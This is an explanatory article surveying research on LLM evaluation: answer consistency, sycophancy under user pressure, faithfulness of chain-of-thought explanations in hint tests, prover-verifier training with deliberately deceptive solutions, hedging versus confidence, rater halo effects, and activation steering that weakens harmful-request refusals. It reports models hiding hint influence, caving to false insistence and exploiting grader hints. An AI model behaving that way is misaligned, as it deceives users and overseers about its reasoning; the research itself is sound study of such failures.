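The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, as GPT-5 mini's were on certain hypotheses. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors involving text.

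These scores probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions weren't perfectly easy for people either. Faisal reports that human raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, less often than the best models. To compare people with models on the strict measure, the raters would also have to answer every question in a family four times.

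### Changing the wording or the person asking

Rewording a question can expose a weakness that repeating it misses, because a model may have memorised the answer to the original. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) gave 60 models 1,171 questions from 30 professional exams, then altered the questions in ways that should have had a predictable effect on the answers. For example, shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question shouldn't change which option is right. Even the best models scored lower on the altered questions, which suggests some of their original marks came from recognising the text.

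Whether answers should be consistent can also depend on who is asking. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 models give different facts to people from different demographic groups who ask the same question. The facts shouldn't vary when the question is about the boiling point of water. But someone in Scotland and someone in England may need different answers about voting rules or benefits, in which case giving both the same answer would mislead one of them.

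### Answers that change from day to day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several chatbots gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to the whole country. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. One of its five criteria was consistency, both over time and across wordings.

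TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports on a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok that began in mid-July 2026. When asked when England last won a major football tournament, several of them correctly answered 2025, the year the women's team won the European Championship, on some days but answered 2022 on others. A user who asked only once could not tell from the answer whether it was correct.

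Asking again could have caught that mistake, but other errors were more persistent. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly allowance for asylum seekers, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A user who compared two chatbots might have found that both gave the outdated figure.

Consistency over time is also the wrong goal when the facts change. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, but DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. A chatbot that always said "Starmer" would have been consistent but wrong for most of the test. Full Fact avoids rewarding this kind of consistency by scoring timeliness separately.

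Overall, Full Fact found many reliable answers and clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. It also saw some answers change for a good reason. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and counted 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected their answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others continued to give the wrong answer.

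### False references that come back

Before each reply, a language model reads everything it wrote earlier in the conversation, so a false statement becomes part of its input. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects later replies. They asked models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding, and had another language model write two follow-up questions. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. For every subject except coding, a model judge then checked whether the source existed and supported the claim.

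Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first reply appeared again later in the conversation. A model that repeats a false court case is consistent with its earlier answer, but withdrawing the reference would help the user more. A score that rewards agreement between turns would penalise that correction.

Fan and colleagues also found that hallucination rates, measured as the share of checkable claims that failed either check, rose in later turns on the tasks that required citations. They argue that models condition on their own earlier mistakes. The repeated references fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a model might invent the same reference again even if it couldn't see the first one. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. A better test would be to remove the false reference from the conversation and check whether the model still repeats it. When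 Zhao and colleagues planted errors at the start of biographies, the rest of the text was about as accurate as it was without them, but this was within a single answer rather than across turns.

Counting repeated false references probably underestimates how many errors persist, because a false claim can cite a real source. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search failed the reference check on only 6.4% of claims, but the cited source didn't support the content of 51.6%. The count would miss one of these unsupported claims if the model repeated it with the same real source.

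In coding, hallucinations became less common in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this is because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. A longer conversation therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. But it's still better to check a doubtful claim in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the new one.

### Dropping a right answer under pressure

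A model can also change its answer too easily. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes messages for testing this that tell the model its answer is wrong and supply a false one. Some only contradict the model, while others add claims of certainty, repeated insistence or a claim that a trusted reference confirms the false answer. None gives an argument or names a reference that anyone could look up.

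Giving in to such messages is a form of sycophancy, which training on human ratings can encourage. It is a failure of both consistency and truthfulness.

How much a model should change its mind depends on how much more likely the message would be if the user were right:

*new odds for the user's answer = old odds × (chance of this message if the user is right ÷ chance if the user is wrong)*

Suppose a model has good reason to be 80% sure of its answer, and the user's answer is the only alternative, so the odds that the user is right are 1 to 4. People object somewhat more often when they are right, so a bare "that's wrong" might multiply those odds by 1.5. The model should then be about 73% sure and keep its answer. Repeating the objection three more times adds almost no evidence, because people who are wrong can be just as stubborn. If the user instead supplies a document that is nine times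 as likely to exist if they are right, the odds become 9 to 4 in their favour, and the model should change its answer.

A model's answers should change with evidence and stay the same when only the wording or the user's insistence changes. Testing this requires two sets of conversations. In the first, the model starts with a right answer and the user pushes a false one without evidence. In the second, the model starts with a wrong answer and the user corrects it with a reliable source. A model that always gives way scores 0% on the first set and 100% on the second, while a model that never changes its answer scores the reverse. Both average 50%, so the evaluator should report the two scores separately.

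Models can score high on both consistency and correctness, at least in some settings, because Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy prompt made models hold to their answers more firmly without making them ignore good evidence.

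## Explanations and stated confidence

A model that changes its answer because a user insisted can write an explanation that never mentions the user. Suppose a user asks which metal conducts electricity best, and the model answers copper. The user asks again, adding that a professor thinks it's silver. The model now answers, "A good conductor has low resistance. Silver has the lowest resistance of any metal at room temperature, so the answer is silver."

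Every sentence in that reply is clear and true. But if the professor's opinion changed the answer, the explanation leaves out the reason for the switch. That omission doesn't matter to a student who wants to know why silver is the answer, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to trust the model on the next question, because a professor who was wrong might have changed the answer just as easily.

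### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In their cautionary example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that doesn't match the program's reasoning. The judge might then act on reasons the program never used.

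They also imagine a program that claims to highlight the words that led to its answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. These highlights are unfaithful because they have nothing to do with how the program chose its answer, but they would still help users make better decisions, since users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights.

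For similar reasons, asking people to rate explanations doesn't measure how faithful they are. People can judge whether the reasons for choosing silver make sense, but they can't see what happened inside the model. One alternative is to delete the words that an explanation treats as most important and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, those words probably mattered less than the explanation implied.

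Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies what the model did and loses information. They want researchers to measure how faithful explanations are, and for which tasks, instead of looking for a single case where an explanation is unfaithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models that gave more plausible explanations also tended to give more faithful ones, though the sample was small.

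### The hint test

In the standard test, which *ReFIne* uses, the experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one. The explanation faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted option in which the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Answers that stay the same don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used this test. When a hint changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's main results and extends the test to newer models.

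Young tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. A model judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. On average, it did so openly in 69.7% of switches, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly better. The type of hint made a large difference:

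| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that newer models are more open than older ones, because Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests three possible reasons for the gap: his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed.

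The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also tried a method that counted any reasoning with certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and used model judges only for the rest. With the professor hint, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the stricter judge. A model that writes "The professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then arrives at B has mentioned the hint without stating that the hint affected its answer.

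Some switches may also have happened by chance, since Young asked each question only once without a hint. If 2% of answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, chance would account for about 120 switches for each type of hint. This is 4% of the switches after the unauthorised-access hint but 18% of those after the earlier-conversation hint. A model that switched by chance would have no influence from the hint to acknowledge, so the 35.5% may be too low.

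Users often see only the final answer, which may reveal less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched models' reasoning and answers for words related to a hint about which option to choose. In 55.4% of the cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested, these words appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4% of cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used them in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers.

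The gap is probably real, but this method may exaggerate it. The search words included "evaluation", "source" and "consistent", which can easily appear in long reasoning unrelated to a hint. The prompt also asked the models only to select an option, so a short answer might omit the hint because it gives no reasoning at all. Such an answer is incomplete but doesn't give a false reason.

### What the hint test misses

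*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar objection to the test itself, arguing that some explanations that fail it are incomplete rather than unfaithful. The paper measured how the rate changed as more explanations were sampled for each question. With a professor hint, the rate for Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 samples, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For two other kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

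This suggests that Gemma could often mention the professor but didn't do so every time. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 explanations would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16), but someone who read only one would miss it 87% of the time.

The test also covers only influences the experimenter plants. A model might choose an option because it remembers the question from training, or because of a stereotype, and no hint would reveal this. A test with only misleading hints, like Young's, would also miss most of the failure found in a study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites. In that study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

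Passing the test doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning produced the answer either. Another method is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the written steps. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found this dependence varied considerably between tasks.

For some problems, a system can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a short program and running it to get the answer. The program faithfully records the calculation, although it doesn't explain why the model chose that program. Young notes that this approach doesn't work for open-ended questions that a program can't express.

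### Training solutions that people can check

A reader may care more about whether a solution is right than about how the model found it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" to mean how easily someone can check a solution. A legible solution needn't be a faithful explanation, since a model could find the answer one way and present a clear proof that uses another.

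Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers, regardless of how readable its solutions were. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

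The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The larger model had two roles, earning rewards in one for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the other for wrong solutions that did. In each round, a new verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the deceptive ones from earlier rounds.

The version that worked best gave convincing solutions priority over correct ones. In the honest role, a solution that the verifier scored below average earned −1 even if it was correct. A solution that scored 0.5 above average earned 0.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong. A correct but obscure solution could therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one, which may explain part of the loss in accuracy. But training worked less well with a reward that put correctness first.

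By the end of training, people could check the model's honest solutions about as well as those it wrote before either kind of training, and the model was more accurate than before. It was still less accurate than the version trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the two versions at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

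Kim and Lee used two models to try to avoid the loss of accuracy that can come from training a single model to be both correct and easy to check. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver alone and 56.9% with the translator, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs.

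This is good evidence that a rewrite can preserve accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which make up about 43% of the total. Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, which is different from explaining how the solver reached it.

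### Matching words to confidence

Readers also use an answer's wording to judge how sure the model is. Hedges such as "probably" and "I think" are faithful when they match the model's internal confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a model's reasoning on this:

*match* = 1 − |decisiveness of the wording − internal confidence|

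Decisiveness and confidence both run from 0 to 1. Suppose "It's Vienna" has a decisiveness of 1 and "It might be Vienna" has 0.5. If the model's confidence is 0.9, the first answer scores 0.9 and the second 0.6. If its confidence is 0.5, the first scores 0.5 and the second 1. The score doesn't depend on whether Vienna is the right answer, so it measures something close to honesty rather than truthfulness.

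A model judge rated how decisive the wording was. Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways: from the probabilities of the words the model chose, from those probabilities combined with the model's internal activity, and from how often the model wrote a consistent step when it tried again. They tested seven models on five sets of difficult questions, and most of the scores they reported for the main models were between 0.65 and 0.8.

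An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right on 62.8% of competition mathematics problems and 6.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the average decisiveness of the wording in its reasoning fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Prompts that had helped other models match their words to their confidence made almost no difference to reasoning models.

Training a model to reason at length can make it sound less sure without making it less confident. Gani and colleagues compared two small models with versions trained on long reasoning examples. These are the results on graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated from word probabilities and internal activity:

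| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions' outputs contained more hesitation and self-questioning, but their estimated confidence rose slightly. The scores cover the reasoning as well as the final answer, so some of that hesitation may be part of solving the problem rather than a way to tell the reader about uncertainty. A high score doesn't prove that wording varies with confidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.88 because its wording was confident almost everywhere and its estimated confidence was also high.

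Researchers can't observe a model's confidence directly, so they have to estimate it. Across whole reasoning traces, Gani and colleagues found a correlation between decisiveness and confidence of 0.63 when they estimated confidence from word probabilities and 0.10 when they used repeated attempts. Whether a model appears to hedge faithfully can therefore depend on which estimate researchers use.

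A logic puzzle avoids this problem, because the evidence determines how sure the answer should be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on puzzles about objects in boxes. If a pencil is in one of three boxes and isn't in the white one, the model should say only that the pencil might be in the blue one. When the evidence left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in ordinary words, 27% when it could say "I don't know" and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

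Mazzaccara and colleagues also examined the model's internal features and concluded that it was certain by default, but that a small group of features could override this. Strengthening 20 of those features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers given in words, but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. They applied this change only to the errors, which wouldn't be marked in advance in a working system.

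### Whether hedges warn of mistakes

A hedge can accurately reflect a model's confidence and still fail to warn readers of an error, because the model may be confident and wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well hedges warn of errors by asking five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, the incomplete question "Of which tribe was this chief?" left out Geronimo's name.

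Models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A hedge was therefore some evidence that an answer was wrong, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

Sadi and colleagues summarise this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A perfect warning would score 1 and a useless one 0.5. Based only on the hedging rates above, only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of such pairs, only the right answer in 8%, and the two tie in the other 70%. Adding half the ties to the 22% gives 0.22 + 0.35, or 0.57. The published figure, which also separates out especially assertive answers, is 0.56.

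The hedges had little practical value. At these rates, a user who ignored every hedged answer would have discarded about 200 of 1,169 answers, 72 of them correct, and lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

Sadi and colleagues didn't count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so some of the wrong answers in the 75.3% figure did contain a mild warning. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They didn't measure the models' internal confidence, so they can't say how many of the unhedged mistakes were ones the models were confident in.

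### The cost of hedging everything

A model could avoid every unhedged mistake by adding "I might be wrong" to all its answers. Few people could then accuse it of misleading them, but the warnings would be useless because they wouldn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Every answer would have the same stated confidence, so the model's AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven with a 95% chance each of being right and three with a 40% chance each. The user should expect about 2.2 mistakes, but has time to check and correct only three answers. If the model hedges only the three doubtful ones, the user can check those and expect about 0.4 mistakes to remain. If it hedges all ten, the user has to pick three at random and can expect about 1.5 mistakes to remain, the same as if the model had hedged none.

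Constant hedging also weakens correct answers. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) points out that users may doubt accurate information if a model hedges when it is confident. It found the opposite fault in GPT-4, which sounded too assertive when its internal certainty was low. Raters can be drawn to an assertive tone, so training on their preferences could make that fault worse, but rewarding caution in every answer would lead models to hedge even when they are confident.

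A specific hedge is more useful to the reader than a vague one. In Sadi and colleagues' study, when a question left out a key detail, models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Only 27 of the 471 guesses stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" is only a few words longer than "Apache", and the user can see exactly what to check.

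## Why scores on different properties rise together

A rater might give an answer such as "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" high marks for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Even when this happens often, the properties may be distinct. Two scores might rise together for at least three reasons, and an evaluator can test for each.

Two properties may share a cause. A model that knows more about Marie Curie will make fewer mistakes about her and leave less out, so its accuracy and completeness both rise. Researchers can test for this by comparing several answers that one model gives to the same question. If the more accurate answers are no more complete than the others, the correlation probably came from differences between models or questions.

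Scores on two properties may rise together because one property is part of the other. A wrong answer to "When does my train leave?" is rarely helpful, but a right answer can also be useless if it comes after the train has left. An evaluator can therefore check for this kind of overlap by looking for many true but unhelpful answers and few helpful but false ones. Sometimes the definitions themselves overlap. In the rating study that Popp, Keck and colleagues report in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, "honesty" includes completeness and relevancy, so an answer can lose marks for honesty by leaving something out.

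A rater may also form one overall impression and let it influence every score. This is the halo effect, which Thorndike documented in human ratings in 1920. To test for it, an evaluator can have different people rate different properties, or ask a model judge about each property in a separate request. If the correlation between scores falls, the halo effect probably caused part of the original correlation. With human raters, some of the fall may come from disagreement between them, so the evaluator also needs to know how well they agree when rating the same property.

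### How weak models can create a correlation

Scores on different properties can rise together because some systems are stronger overall, as Min and colleagues' summarisation results show. Across the eight systems they tested in English, the correlation between average faithfulness and average completeness, calculated from their published scores, is 0.88, but among the six large language models it is only 0.49. The other two systems, BART and mT5, are older and much weaker, with mT5 scoring only 12.3% for faithfulness and 3.8% for completeness. A halo effect is an unlikely explanation for the correlation, because annotators judged the two properties in separate tasks.

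In Chinese, the same six models' scores correlate at 0.81, perhaps because the models differ more in how well they handle Chinese. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the English figures show that a high correlation can depend on which models are tested.

### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2

Reward models learn from human ratings, so they can also learn the correlations in those ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes 21,362 answers that NVIDIA released for training reward models. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness. The table shows how strongly the other four correlate with helpfulness in this dataset and in the original HelpSteer.

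| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Wang and colleagues think correctness matters more in the newer data because stronger models wrote the answers. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so factual mistakes mattered more. Better measurement may also explain part of the rise, since the original dataset had only one rater per answer and random rating errors usually weaken correlations.

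With a correlation of 0.943, correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.943²). If helpfulness were an equal mix of correctness and one unrelated quality, the correlation would be about 0.71. The raters therefore either treated correctness as nearly all of helpfulness or based both scores on the same impression.

The agreement between raters gives a clue. On each of the two attributes, two people's ratings agreed at about 0.79. If the published correlation uses averages of three ratings, a standard formula predicts how well two separate groups of three would agree about helpfulness:

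*agreement between groups* = 3 × 0.79 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

Helpfulness ratings therefore seem to match correctness ratings at least as closely as they would match a second group's helpfulness ratings. This suggests that a rater's errors affect both scores. Such shared errors aren't necessarily a halo effect, because a rater who misses a false claim can sincerely mark the answer as both correct and helpful.

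Wang and colleagues trained reward models with five outputs, one for each attribute. Such a model can do well on both helpfulness and correctness by learning almost the same thing for each. Even a linear prediction of correctness from helpfulness would typically be off by only about 0.4 points. The data contain few answers from which a model could learn the difference, such as true answers that miss the point or false ones that seem useful.

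The correctness output is therefore a poor check on the helpfulness output. If an assertive tone leads raters to miss mistakes, both outputs can learn to reward that tone, and a developer who adds the two scores counts nearly the same rating twice. Verbosity is easier to separate because it barely correlates with helpfulness. The larger of the two reward models chose the better answer 92.0% of the time on a standard test. This shows that it predicts preferences well, but not that its five outputs measure different properties.

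### Model judges that mix up criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different properties of a summary were more alike than people's. To investigate, they had GPT-4 damage 1,000 texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular property. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which scores each kind of damage should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria. The table shows how far three of its scores fell, on a five-point scale.

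| Damage | Fluency | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| A fact that contradicts the source | 2.80 | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Unsupported details | 0.27 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| A missing sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

A contradiction lowered the fluency score almost as much as the faithfulness score, although a false sentence can read just as smoothly as a true one. Removing a sentence hardly changed the score for informativeness, a property close to completeness. A judge can therefore mark down a property that is intact and miss damage to another.

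GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often, but it also changed unrelated scores more. Telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly and unreliably. These models are old, so the figures don't show how much current judges confuse the criteria.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 newer judges on school essays. On 977 essays in Portuguese, the average correlation between a judge's scores for five writing skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. Sunkavalli attributes most of this correlation to real differences between essays, since a good writer is often good at several things. After a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality and each judge's harshness, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26.

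Asking about each skill in a separate request roughly halved this remaining correlation in six cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. This is good evidence of halo, because the essays and judges were the same in both setups. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges score one criterion at a time in its main tests to avoid halo. The drawback is that scoring five criteria takes five requests.

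Model judges don't clearly show more halo than people. When Sunkavalli compared them with trained human raters on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two people who had marked each set. But this comparison came after the planned one, which used different essays for people and models and suggested that the models showed more halo. The estimates also depend heavily on how halo is calculated, with the same human raters scoring 0.00 to 0.26 in one version and 0.36 to 0.59 in another. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

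Reliable scores don't rule out a halo effect either. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that model judges were reliable on every criterion in SummEval, a set of news summaries. A judge that used its overall impression to score all four criteria could be just as reliable.

Using a different judge model for each property may help. In Min and colleagues' English tests, Qwen 2.5 72B's scores correlated best with human ratings for faithfulness (0.67), while GPT-4o's correlated best for completeness (0.74).

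### Averaging Bias in human faithfulness ratings

An overall impression can also hide differences within a single property. Many benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but they collect one human verdict on the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people's verdicts follow this rule.

They had five open-weight models mark each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0), then combined the marks by taking either the minimum or the mean. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 with the minimum, which follows the strict rule, and 0.67 with the mean, which gives partial credit. The table shows how well each method matched the human verdicts when Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges, marked the sentences.

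| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The mean matched people's verdicts better with all five judges on AggreFact-Other (by up to 0.11) and HaluEval (by up to 0.12). On the other two benchmarks, it did so with three of the five.

Mistakes by the model judges could produce a similar pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0. A judge that is wrong about 12% of sentences would fail 64% of fully faithful eight-sentence summaries (1 − 0.88^8). Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and proved that errors at the rates they found couldn't put the mean ahead if people followed the strict rule. However, the proof assumes that judges make errors independently and are equally likely to err in either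 direction.

More direct evidence is that all five judges found an unsupported sentence in 40% of the summaries people had labelled faithful in AggreFact-Other, 14% in HaluEval, 7% in DiverSumm and 2% in AggreFact-CNN. An annotator checked up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors. If the same rates hold for the unchecked summaries, roughly three in ten "faithful" labels in AggreFact-Other are wrong, and about one in eight in HaluEval.

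Some of these errors may have causes other than averaging. For example, some HaluEval summaries contain leftover website text, which an annotator might not have considered part of the summary. But a small gap between the two correlations doesn't show that the labels are sound. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the verdicts followed an averaging rule.

Researchers often rank faithfulness checkers by how well they agree with human labels. Suppose a ten-sentence summary of a patient's records gets one dose wrong, and a person labels it faithful. A checker that catches the wrong dose will score lower on that summary than one that misses it. A model trained on such labels could also learn that one error in a long summary is acceptable.

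Labeling each sentence would help, although one sentence can contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they split sentences into smaller claims on two other benchmarks, one of them by Min and colleagues.

### When truthfulness weakens refusals

A shared cause inside a model can also push two properties in opposite directions. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that making a model more truthful could weaken its refusals of harmful requests. (These refusals are a safety measure, not a form of abstention.)

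They trained a small add-on for Llama-3-8B on false answers from TruthfulQA and used it to find a direction in the model's internal activity that led to false answers. They then shifted that activity in the opposite direction. The last two columns show how often the model gave unsafe replies to two sets of harmful requests.

| Strength of push | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
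|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two earlier methods of making models more truthful also led to more unsafe replies. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. They turned off each head in turn and compared the effects on right and wrong answers:

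*head's influence* = fall in log-probability of the wrong answer − fall in log-probability of the right answer

A positive result means that the head favours the wrong answer. The researchers used a similar test to find heads that favour refusing harmful requests, and many heads appeared in both groups. Pushing the model towards truthfulness also weakened the refusal heads. When they altered the activity of the 20 most important shared heads, unsafe replies increased.

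This shows that the shared heads matter for refusals, but it is weaker evidence that they cause the trade-off, because disrupting refusal heads should weaken refusals whether or not those heads also affect truthfulness. A useful comparison would be an equally strong push in a random direction, which would show how much any large disturbance weakens refusals.

To protect refusals, Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into simpler features, to separate features linked to refusal from those linked to false answers. Then, during further training, they removed the part of each update that would have changed the refusal features:

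*protected update* = *original update* − *part that affects refusal features*

They tested this by training Llama on harmless common-sense questions. With the fix, 0.58% of replies on AdvBench were unsafe, compared with 2.88% for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tests was slightly lower with the fix, at 75.1% compared with 76.4% for LoRA. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, 4.0% of replies were unsafe with the fix and 55.2% with LoRA.

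The fix works well for this kind of training, but the gain in truthfulness was small. Llama's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8% to 36.5% after the harmless training. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't show that the fix preserves refusals under the strong push that raised accuracy from 14.4% to 26.1%. They also tested it on only two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

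### Damaging answers on purpose

An evaluator can adapt Hu and colleagues' method to check whether scores measure separate properties. The evaluator starts with about 100 good answers and makes several copies of each, damaging each copy in one way, such as changing a figure, deleting an important fact or replacing plain wording with jargon. Another copy, with only harmless rewording, shows how much scores vary when nothing important has changed.

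Before scoring, evaluators should write down which scores each edit should affect and have someone check that the edits changed only what was intended. The judge should then score the copies one at a time, in shuffled order. Comparing each copy with its original also cancels out differences in harshness between judges. Sunkavalli's judges, for example, gave the same essays average scores that differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

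These invented results show the average change on a five-point scale:

| Change to the answer | Truthfulness | Completeness | Readability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure made false | −1.6 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| One important fact deleted | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Jargon and long sentences | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Harmless rewording | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

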